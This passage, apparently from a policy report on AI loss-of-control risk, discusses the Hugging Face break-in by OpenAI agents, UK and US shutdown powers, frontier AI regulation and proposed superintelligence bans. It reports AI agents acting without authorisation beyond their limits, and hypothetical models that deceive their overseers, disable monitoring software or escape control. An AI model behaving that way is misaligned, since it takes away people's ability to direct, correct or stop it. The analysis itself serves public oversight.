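The public response was limited. The FBI declined to comment to Reuters. A break-in at one company that contained it within days would probably not have reached orange on the American scale of cyber incidents, so there was no obvious reason for a high-level federal response. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations on 20 August to limit what AI agents can reach, monitor what they do and keep the ability to shut them down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). The advice was sensible and close to the Apollo playbook, but it came more than a month after the attack.

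Private companies also did most of the recovery work. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens. In a statement updated on 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the security firm CrowdStrike was helping it check what the models had done in its own network, at Hugging Face and to other third parties. The research groups METR and Redwood Research were assessing the models' behaviour. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, in this and other incidents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. If the agents had left something harmful behind in one of those organisations, officials would have had to rely on OpenAI to find it.

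### The December 2026 encryption warning

Five months later, American officials responded to another AI danger much more confidently. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement after AI companies disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not see "an immediate and widespread threat", but they called on industry and government to upgrade quickly.

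The NSA also issued detailed advice to operators of national security systems. It told them to list where they use public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely, and to sort out equipment they can't update, according to CyberScoop's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). They were to isolate and monitor any systems they could not fix at once, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large technology companies endorsed the guidance the same day.

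Officials could be this specific because most of the plan already existed, and the December warning told people to carry it out sooner. Researchers have known since the 1990s that a large quantum computer would break much of modern encryption, and NIST published its first replacement standards in August 2024, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. In June 2026 Trump ordered a faster national move to those standards, put the budget office and the National Cyber Director in charge, and told each agency to appoint its own lead (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, 2026). High-value systems must adopt the new standards by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use.

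Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, moved its own deadline from 2029 to 2027, according to WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection.

The response looks fast, but the agencies have not said when the companies told them, so outsiders can't measure how fast it was. It was also easier than dealing with a runaway agent would be, because nobody had to find an attacker and officials could recommend tested replacements. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advice, which he saw as a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency.

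Communication was the weakest part. Officials did not name the vulnerable algorithms or describe the discoveries. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) described the rumours that followed. Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that the two main kinds of encryption on the web were affected. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that a widely used one was broken, though he added that cryptographers use "broken" in a special sense. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

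The timing made the confusion worse. On 30 November Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards that officials were urging everyone to adopt. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reported that a group of 21 independent cryptographers judged that the attack fell far short of breaking either standard. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in the new standards. CyberScoop linked the NSA's advice to Anthropic's papers, whereas Soghoian thought it concerned separate findings that the companies had disclosed privately. A bank's IT staff could easily have concluded that both the old and the new encryption were failing.

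There is good reason for secrecy, since naming the weak algorithm would tell attackers where to look. But people who don't know which systems are most exposed can't decide which to replace first. Soghoian feared a rushed upgrade that would cost more than a planned one and could take down important systems. Officials could have reduced that risk by ranking systems by urgency without explaining the ranking, and by publishing NIST's reassurance on the same day as the warning.

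The NSA's advisory also treated the ability to replace cryptography as at least as important as its strength, because equipment agencies buy now may stay in use for years. Governments could apply the same rule to the AI they buy. If a hospital can't work for a day without a particular AI agent, an official will be very reluctant to order it switched off, however good the plan. Public bodies could require suppliers to show that each service runs without its AI system, and could practise running it that way for one day a year.

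## Legal power to stop a dangerous system

An emergency plan can name the official who orders a model switched off, but the company can refuse unless a law obliges it to obey. Suppose a model running in a British data centre seems to be directing break-ins at electricity companies, and its developer, which has thousands of paying customers, disputes the evidence and refuses to turn it off. British ministers would have to find a law that covered the case. American officials would have the same problem if the data centre were in the United States.

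### Powers that already exist

Britain's broadest emergency law is Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Ministers can use it when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens the country's security. Human welfare includes supplies of energy, food, water and money, health services, and communications. The emergency must be happening or about to happen, new regulations must be needed urgently, and existing law must be too slow or too weak. Ministers can then make regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including banning specified activities and confiscating property.

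Ministers could therefore probably order the Slough data centre to stop running the model, since attacks on the electricity supply fit the trigger well. They would have a weaker case if the model had not attacked anything and testers had only caught it deceiving its overseers, because a court might doubt that an emergency was about to occur. The regulations must be proportionate, and they lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval they expire after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. Breaking them carries at most three months in prison, which might not deter the head of a very rich company. No government used these powers in the Act's first twenty years, even during Covid, so nobody knows how well they would work on an AI company.

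The American federal government has no power this general. The president can use the Defense Production Act of 1950 without declaring an emergency, if he judges that an action serves the national defence, which the law defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. The act lets him allocate materials, services and facilities, collect information from industry, and make companies put government orders first. President Biden relied on it for his 2023 reporting rules on powerful models. But Congress wrote the act to get things made. A government lawyer might argue that the president could allocate all of a data centre's capacity to the Pentagon, leaving none for the dangerous model, but the company would challenge this in court.

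The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, but only after declaring a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president might use this power to stop an American cloud company from doing business with a Chinese AI developer. It is poorly suited to stopping an American company's own model, because the threat would have begun at home. Acting without a statute would also be legally risky. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War.

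State governors may have the widest formal powers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that many state disaster laws, written with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. After declaring a disaster, a governor can often suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. The governor of Virginia might therefore be able to close the data centre, but the developer could move the model to machines in Ohio the same day.

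No American law was written specifically to let the government stop a dangerous AI system, although disaster laws provide some power to act. A column in The Progressive, a left-wing magazine, slightly overstated the problem when it complained that California makes companies report AI catastrophes but that no government body has the power to do anything about them. When White House officials wanted Anthropic to hold back its Mythos model in the spring of 2026, they could only ask the company to do so.

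### The British argument over a kill switch

In 2026 British parliamentarians tried to create a legal power to stop dangerous AI systems through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed the first version in the Commons as *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). Eleven other MPs sponsored it, including two Conservatives and a member of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party. ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, worked with Sobel on it, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The Commons had not considered the clause by early June, and the Bill then went to the House of Lords.

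Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tabled a revised version there in August. The text, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would let a minister direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that many people or essential services in Britain use. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network has been compromised, that an AI system caused or contributed to this, and that the result is a "catastrophic risk". That means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

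The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. Data centres and AI providers would have to install the equipment needed to carry out an order, keep a secure line open to the government and rehearse regularly. They could not restart until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. Anyone who broke these rules could go to prison for up to two years. Companies could ask the High Court to cancel measures that ministers had enforced against them, or to award compensation.

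The clause would have worked reasonably well in the Slough case, but it has gaps. Under the clause, regulations "may" confer the power, so even if it had passed, a minister who disliked the idea could have written no regulations. It also does little about a model that a company uses only internally, like those behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the power over AI systems covers only those available to the public or to essential services. To stop an internal model running in Britain, the minister would have to close the whole data centre, including anything else running there.

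The government rejected the proposal on 11 September. In LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026), a spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. They added that companies were responsible for making their products safe, and that the Bill would strengthen the country's defences anyway. Officials were still considering "targeted" measures for the worst risks. Mondaq (2026), which publishes law firms' briefings, noted that the government's opposition did not stop the amendments progressing but made a kill switch much less likely to become law soon.

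The first half of the government's argument is correct, but the amendment did not depend on turning AI off everywhere. A minister who closed the Slough data centre would stop the attacks coming from it, even if the developer kept other copies of the system in Texas. Clement-Jones had claimed that ministers "currently lack clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown". If ministers thought that the 2004 Act was enough, or that the Bill's separate power to give national security directions to particular organisations would cover the case, they could have said so in reply. The Bill brings large data centres under regulation for the first time, so a national security direction might apply to the one near Slough, but it is uncertain whether such a direction could close it.

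Since then the government has moved towards finding out about incidents but has not taken a power to end them. In a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Narayan said ministers were considering how the Bill could cover "loss of control risks", for example by having near misses identified and reported. A week later the government tabled its own AI clause. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause is meant to help understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed regulations to follow.

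Commentators disagreed about how far the government's clause went. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that ministers would gain very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refused. Miller, a businessman whose company monitors AI agents, described a narrower power in the opinion piece *Cyber security*: to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. Neither writer described a power to shut anything down. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister said he might have to write to her.

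Other peers proposed changes to the Bill that would affect the response to an emergency. Lord Tarassenko sought statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, and cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason. Clement-Jones and Lord Birt each wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience to replace the separate regulators for each sector, which would make clear whom a data centre should contact. The government has so far rejected this. Baroness Neville-Jones proposed narrowing the definition of an incident from an event "capable of having" a harmful effect to one "likely to have" it. Companies would have less to report, but the narrower definition would exclude many of the near misses that Narayan wanted to hear about.

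### Why legislate before a crisis

The column in The Progressive makes the usual case that the government should be able to shut down a dangerous system the moment a crisis begins, "not after weeks of congressional debate". The speed of recent incidents supports this. The intrusion at Hugging Face was over within three days, too little time for Congress to pass a law. The column also suggests keeping draft legislation ready to pass when the political moment arrives. This is a weaker remedy, because even a well-drafted bill still has to get through Congress.

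Speed is a weaker argument for legislating early in Britain, because the 2004 Act allows ministers to act first and ask Parliament afterwards. A better reason is that emergency regulations cannot instantly supply the equipment a shutdown needs. Switching off one model without disrupting others also requires records of which machines it runs on, staff who can identify a genuine government order, and practice. Companies need months to arrange these things and have little commercial reason to do so unprompted. The duties to install equipment and rehearse were therefore the most valuable part of Clement-Jones's clause. The government could impose them even if it never took the shutdown power, and use the 2004 Act in an emergency.

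Civil libertarians and campaigners for a kill switch can agree that a law passed in calm conditions is also likely to contain better safeguards than one passed in a panic.

### The case against broad powers

The Cato Institute mainly argues that emergency powers outlast emergencies. Under a 1945 law, Michigan's governor could renew a state of emergency without limit, until the state's Supreme Court struck the law down during the pandemic. In 2021 Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution so that a declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Kentucky and Ohio also imposed limits. All of these reforms came after governors had used the powers and opinions about them had divided along party lines.

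Cato wants lawmakers to define objectively what can trigger an emergency declaration over AI, and suggests requiring a finding by technical experts independent of the company involved. Public anxiety would not be enough, nor would a laboratory's internal warning that nobody outside has examined. Under its proposal, a declaration would lapse within about 14 days unless the legislature approved it, and each renewal would need a new vote and fresh evidence. The law would also list which powers apply to AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping, such as commandeering property.

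By these standards the British amendment did poorly. One minister's reasonable belief would have been enough to trigger it, without an independent finding. Parliament would have received a report and a debate, but the clause did not require a vote and set no time limit on a shutdown. The 2004 Act does better, because its regulations need both Houses' approval and expire. The amendment also defined an AI system so widely that it would include the software that chooses what people see on a social network. Closing a social network to quieten a protest would still have been unlawful, because the minister would have had to show a compromised network and a catastrophic risk. But the company might have had to prove in court that the order was unlawful while its service was down.

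Cato says its reforms would not prevent a governor from responding in the first hours of a crisis. That is true of the vote and the time limit, but much less clear for the independent finding, because outside experts might need weeks to examine a model and would depend on the company for access. The company's own warning matters less than Cato assumes, since a company that believes its model is dangerous can usually switch it off without an order. An order is needed when the company disagrees, and the evidence will then probably come from a victim, an employee or a government laboratory.

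The law could keep most of Cato's protection by letting a minister order a shutdown for 72 hours on reasonable suspicion and requiring an independent finding for anything longer. A mistaken order would then leave customers without service for three days, which is serious but recoverable, and the company should receive compensation. A minister could still issue one 72-hour order after another, so the law would have to forbid repeat orders based on the same evidence.

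### Where a shutdown order fails

If the Slough model were open-weight, an order to its developer would not affect copies that others had downloaded, so ministers would have to order everyone running it to stop. Such an order would work against large cloud companies, and few people own the expensive servers that the most capable open models need, so it might remove most of the computing power available to the model in Britain.

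The Bill would leave smaller data centres unregulated. It would cover independent data centres with at least one megawatt of computing equipment, and data centres that a company runs only for itself with at least ten, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. A server with eight leading AI chips draws roughly 10 to 15 kilowatts, so an independent site just below the threshold could hold more than 60 such servers without Ofcom, the regulator, having any reason to know about it.

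The government's objection is strongest for a model that runs abroad. Smith points out that Britain has no general-purpose model developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. If a model were attacking British power companies from a data centre in Texas, a minister could block British customers from using it, but that would punish them without stopping the attacks. Another Mondaq briefing concludes that a kill switch can work only with international agreement on when and how to use it. That is right for this case, although a British power would still be useful if the American government asked Britain to shut down copies running near Slough.

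Foreign governments can also withhold models from Britain. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining frontier models before the AI Security Institute resumed its tests in October. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reported that in early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law to force developers to accept independent testing, because Britain might lose access to the best models. This worry applies less to a shutdown power, because a testing duty burdens a company with every new model, whereas a well-drafted emergency power would require only some equipment and drills in an ordinary year.

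The hardest case is a dangerous model that essential services depend on. In June 2024 criminals disabled the computers of Synnovis, a company that processes blood tests for London hospitals. The attack delayed 11,000 appointments and forced hospitals to suspend blood transfusions, according to a ministerial speech on Westminster Brief. If those hospitals had come to rely on an AI model to read scans and match blood, a minister who ordered it shut down immediately could do similar damage. Clement-Jones's definition of catastrophic risk includes large-scale disruption to essential services, so the order might cause the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

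An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argued in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* that large organisations run thousands of models and agents on shared systems, and should be able to cut off one agent's passwords and network connections without affecting the rest. His company sells to such organisations, but the advice is sound for a fault in one agent at one hospital. It would not contain a fault in the model itself, because every hospital that uses the model would have the same problem.

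The UK government has proposed a useful precedent for stopping an AI system that hospitals depend on, though it designed the powers for suppliers linked to hostile states. According to ITPro's *UK gov floats new essential services measures*, ministers would be able to direct essential services to add security measures, withdraw a supplier's products in stages or, in the worst cases, stop buying them. If hospitals used an AI model to read scans, a staged order might cut its internet connection within the hour, so that it could still read scans but not contact anything outside, and then give doctors two weeks to switch to another system. A capable model might do harm in those two weeks, for example by giving wrong readings. The minister would have to weigh that risk against cancelled operations, and would need advice from both doctors and AI specialists.

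## Rules that bind developers before anything goes wrong

Preventive rules apply while a company is training, testing or releasing a model, whether or not the model ever harms anyone. A shutdown order, by contrast, deals with a system that has already become dangerous.

A preventive rule does little about loss of control unless it names or clearly covers that risk. Its effect also depends on whom it binds, what it requires and who can punish violations. In early December 2026 the European Union, California and China had binding rules in force, New York's were due to start on 1 January 2027, and Britain had none written for frontier AI developers.

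### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. More than 30 models had passed that threshold by mid-2025. Their developers must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft.

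These duties are vague, so independent experts drew up a Code of Practice for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. The Code lists loss of control among four risks that every signatory must examine, along with hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories must define levels of risk in advance, test each model against them, and give the Commission's AI Office a report by the time they release the model. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers loss of control.

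The Code's weak point is that each company decides how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a company declares that it will release a model as long as the model disables its monitoring software in no more than one test in ten. The AI Office could object that this is reckless, but the Code sets no numerical limit that the company would have broken.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act is aimed at models put on the European market, so it would probably not apply to one that a company used only in its own laboratory.

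### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, also covers models that a company uses only internally. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety plan that addresses "catastrophic risk", defined as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The law lists a model evading the control of its developer or user as one possible cause. The plan must also cover the risk of a model getting round oversight when used inside the company, and the company must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use.

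But no Californian official can reject a weak plan or block a model. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own plan or lies about it, for up to $1 million per violation. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be required to publish a plan.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's law has no such ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with lawmakers to rewrite it along the lines of California's law, and the rewrite removed the prohibition. The final version gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California usually allows 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers,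 and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

### The federal government against the states

Federal law puts no comparable duties on developers, and the federal review of new models is voluntary. The federal government has put more effort into blocking state AI laws than into regulating developers itself. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year freeze on enforcing those laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

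The White House also lobbied against individual bills, including one by Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives. His bill was much like California's law, with a public safety plan, a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and a right for whistleblowers to sue. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so opposing the White House on AI did not obviously hurt him with Republican voters.

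The Great American AI Act, the draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June, included a three-year freeze on state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it, warning that the industry would use it in court to strike down state measures. Obernolte and Trahan then introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. That would remove most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, though on 19 November Trahan proposed letting states keep more protective laws.

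A single national standard is a reasonable aim, since fifty different safety plans would waste time. But California, New York and Utah had settled on very similar texts, so the differing state rules that companies complain about were mostly hypothetical, at least for frontier models. If Congress overrode the state laws without imposing duties at least as strict, it would remove the only binding US rules on this risk. Ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up the pending oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

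### China

China's rules are the hardest to satisfy, but they test for something else. Since August 2023, companies that want to offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The regulator can suspend a service that breaks the rules. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

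In practice the assessment mostly covers chatbot output. The technical standard behind it lists 31 kinds of risk, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", and does not include loss of control. A model that a company uses only for its own research does not need an assessment. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for closer monitoring of AI risks but does not specify what developers must do. The passages about AI copying itself and seizing power are in the 2024 safety framework, which is not binding.

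Still, China already has an office that can block a chatbot's public release. If its leaders came to fear losing control of AI as much as they fear dissent, they could add a test to a process that companies already go through. American officials would have to create the process first.

| Rules | Do they cover loss of control? | Whom they bind | What they require | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
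| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, by name in the Code | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations on the EU market | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | European Commission: fines of up to 3% of turnover, withdrawal of models |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, mainly those with revenue over $500 million | A public safety plan, incident reports, summaries of internal risks | Attorney general: up to $1 million per violation |
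| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, on the Californian model | Large developers of frontier models | A public safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours | Attorney general: up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| China's generative AI rules | No | Companies offering generative AI to the public | Security assessment, registration, labels | Cyberspace Administration: can suspend a service |

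### Britain's promised bill

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. After Labour won the election, the government said in that July's King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation, that it would seek to establish such rules, but it listed no bill to do so. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said legislation would come the following year.

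The bill did not come, and in November 2025 a minister told peers that she could not confirm the timing of any bill, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). In a written answer on Parallel Parliament that month, Baroness Lloyd said that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and that existing rules already covered AI. A new session of Parliament began in May 2026, again without an AI bill. In the Lords on 4 June, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, called for a law "now" that would cover every sector, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026). When peers asked about legislation again in July, the minister pointed to a bill meant to make regulation better for growth and to the work of the AI Security Institute, according to Westminster Brief.

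The government's main defence is that Britain regulates AI where people use it. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told MPs that a series of regulations apply "at the point of use", and that ministers had taken powers to bring unregulated chatbots under the Crime and Policing Act 2026. This approach lets a medical regulator check an AI system that reads hospital scans, but it doesn't cover a model that escapes from a laboratory during training, because no regulator is responsible for a product that nobody has started to use.

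In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI law with stronger independent oversight and duties that increase with the risk a system poses. Its chair had told Narayan, the AI minister, at a February hearing that critics thought the government was putting innovation ahead of effective regulation, according to a UK Parliament transcript. In October Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. The government's reply to the committee, on 20 November, stressed the role of existing regulators.

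Ten days later Burnham gave MPs a different reason for waiting. He wanted countries to agree on common principles before Britain passed its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He acknowledged that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill did not fully deal with the problem, and that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before the G20 summit. There is still no timetable for an AI bill.

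A British AI bill that waited for the G20 summit in November 2027 and the next King's Speech, which Mondaq does not expect before late 2027, would probably not become law until 2028, four years after the manifesto. Companies that work in many countries would prefer one set of rules, and a law written now might clash with whatever the G20 agrees. But the EU's Code was ready within a year of the AI Act coming into force, and Britain could have copied the parts it liked.

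### Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence

Backbench MPs have proposed a much stricter law. On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a backbencher a short speech in favour of a new law. ControlAI drafted the bill.

The bill defines the systems it would ban by their effects rather than their intelligence. In ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, an earlier draft that may differ from Sobel's in places, a superintelligence is an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain authorities (the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police). Deliberately developing such a system, or recklessly risking its development, would be a crime. Individuals could go to prison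 for life, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would normally have the model destroyed.

Nobody can safely check whether a system meets this definition, because the only conclusive proof would be watching it defeat the police or the army. The draft therefore depends on controlling three kinds of "precursor":

- **Resources**, chiefly the specialised chips that train AI. The largest suppliers of computing power would record who uses it and for what, and every supplier would have to report suspicious customers, much as banks report suspected money laundering.
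- **Skills**, meaning the ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop weapons without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering training data.
- **Accelerants**, chiefly automated AI research. It would be a crime to let AI systems do a substantial part of this research if people had not approved each important stage beforehand.

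The rule on automated research is the most valuable part of the draft because it directly addresses recursive self-improvement and investigators could check a company's records for evidence of approval.

The rule on skills is far too broad. Under the draft, work designed to make a model materially better at hacking counts as helping to develop superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence. A British security firm that trained a model to break into banks' networks so the banks could fix the weaknesses might be committing a crime that carries a life sentence. Ministers are now paying for defences against AI-assisted hacking, many of which depend on similar work.

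The draft would also require the home secretary to write plans for a superintelligence emergency within six months and to test them in an exercise every six months after that. Ministers have not yet named any such plan. Parliament could pass this duty without the rest of the draft, and people who oppose a ban would have little reason to object.

### What happened to it

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers from several parties asked Burnham to support the bill and seek an international agreement through the G20 (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The government said the bill was not the right approach but that it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

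The bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, on 13 November, but MPs did not debate it that day. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists 22 other backbench bills for the sitting but not Sobel's. MPs often postpone their own bills, so its absence doesn't mean that the Commons rejected it. Backbench bills rarely become law without the government's support. On 19 November the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to lead a debate on regulating advanced AI, which *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber.

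### The Sanders and Casar bill

The American proposal is harsher in one way, because it would stop work on some systems that are not superintelligent. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a review process in place. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could dissolve companies that broke it (a "corporate death penalty").

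*Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that a US bill would pause work on AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Europe requires companies to test models above the same threshold. Both versions of the bill were still in committee in late November. The bill faces long odds, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and its sponsors will have to introduce it again in January.

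Accounts of the bill's definition of superintelligence differ. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. A summary of the bill quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) sets a lower threshold, covering AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A company could much more easily argue that its current model falls short of the press release's definition than of the summary's.

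### Testing the definitions

Two imaginary systems show how the British and American definitions differ. Locksmith cannot write a letter but can break into almost any network, including police and army networks. Scholar outperforms professors in most subjects. It runs on one computer in a university library, with no internet connection, and answers students' questions.

The British bill would ban Locksmith because it could make the police ineffective. The American bill would ban it only if hacking alone were enough to disempower humanity or overthrow the government, which experts would dispute. The American bill would ban Scholar outright, although it only answers questions. The British bill would allow Scholar as long as it could not threaten the authorities. It probably couldn't from the library, but it might if a student copied it onto a computer with an internet connection. The British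 bill's definition does not settle whether a court should judge the system as installed or as someone else might install it. The second, more cautious reading makes more sense because software is easy to copy, but it would ban far more systems.

The British definition is closer to the real danger, which is that people might be unable to stop a system. Oddly, the definition would make Locksmith illegal even if it always did exactly what its owner asked, because the test is what a system can do, regardless of whether it obeys. That is sensible because nobody can yet reliably verify that a system will obey.

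### The case for a ban

European and Californian rules require companies to manage the risk of losing control of AI. If the AI Security Institute's directors are right to doubt that existing safety techniques will work on much more capable systems, a company could follow every rule in the Code of Practice and still build a system that nobody could control. Supporters of a ban conclude that companies should not build these more capable systems until they know how to make them safe.

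Another argument for a ban is that a law applying only once a superintelligence existed would come too late, because by the British definition the system could defeat the officials sent to switch it off. Sobel calls recent incidents an "early warning shot" and doubts that there will be many more.

Some people in the industry agree. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity", the Los Angeles Times reported. A company that stops alone loses customers to its rivals, but a ban would stop its rivals too, at least within one country.

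### The case against it

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has called for slower progress, argued on 30 November that a pause or ban was neither feasible nor desirable. He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expected great benefits, and he thought it possible to build AI safely, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. His argument depends most on the third reason, because a ban would needlessly give up the benefits if AI can be made safe in time, but those benefits will not arrive if it can't. Anthropic would lose a great deal from a ban, which is a reason to want evidence beyond Amodei's own confidence.

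A second objection is that nobody would know when a developer had broken the law. This problem came up in Bloomington, Indiana, where the city council voted 7–0 in November to ban superintelligence. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, compared the measure to a ban on drugs that are "too strong", according to Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026). Dave Rollo, who wrote the ordinance, admitted that it was unenforceable for now but hoped that hundreds of cities would copy it and force higher levels of government to act. The mayor, Kerry Thomson, announced a veto, partly because enforcement might mean monitoring private digital activity, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026).

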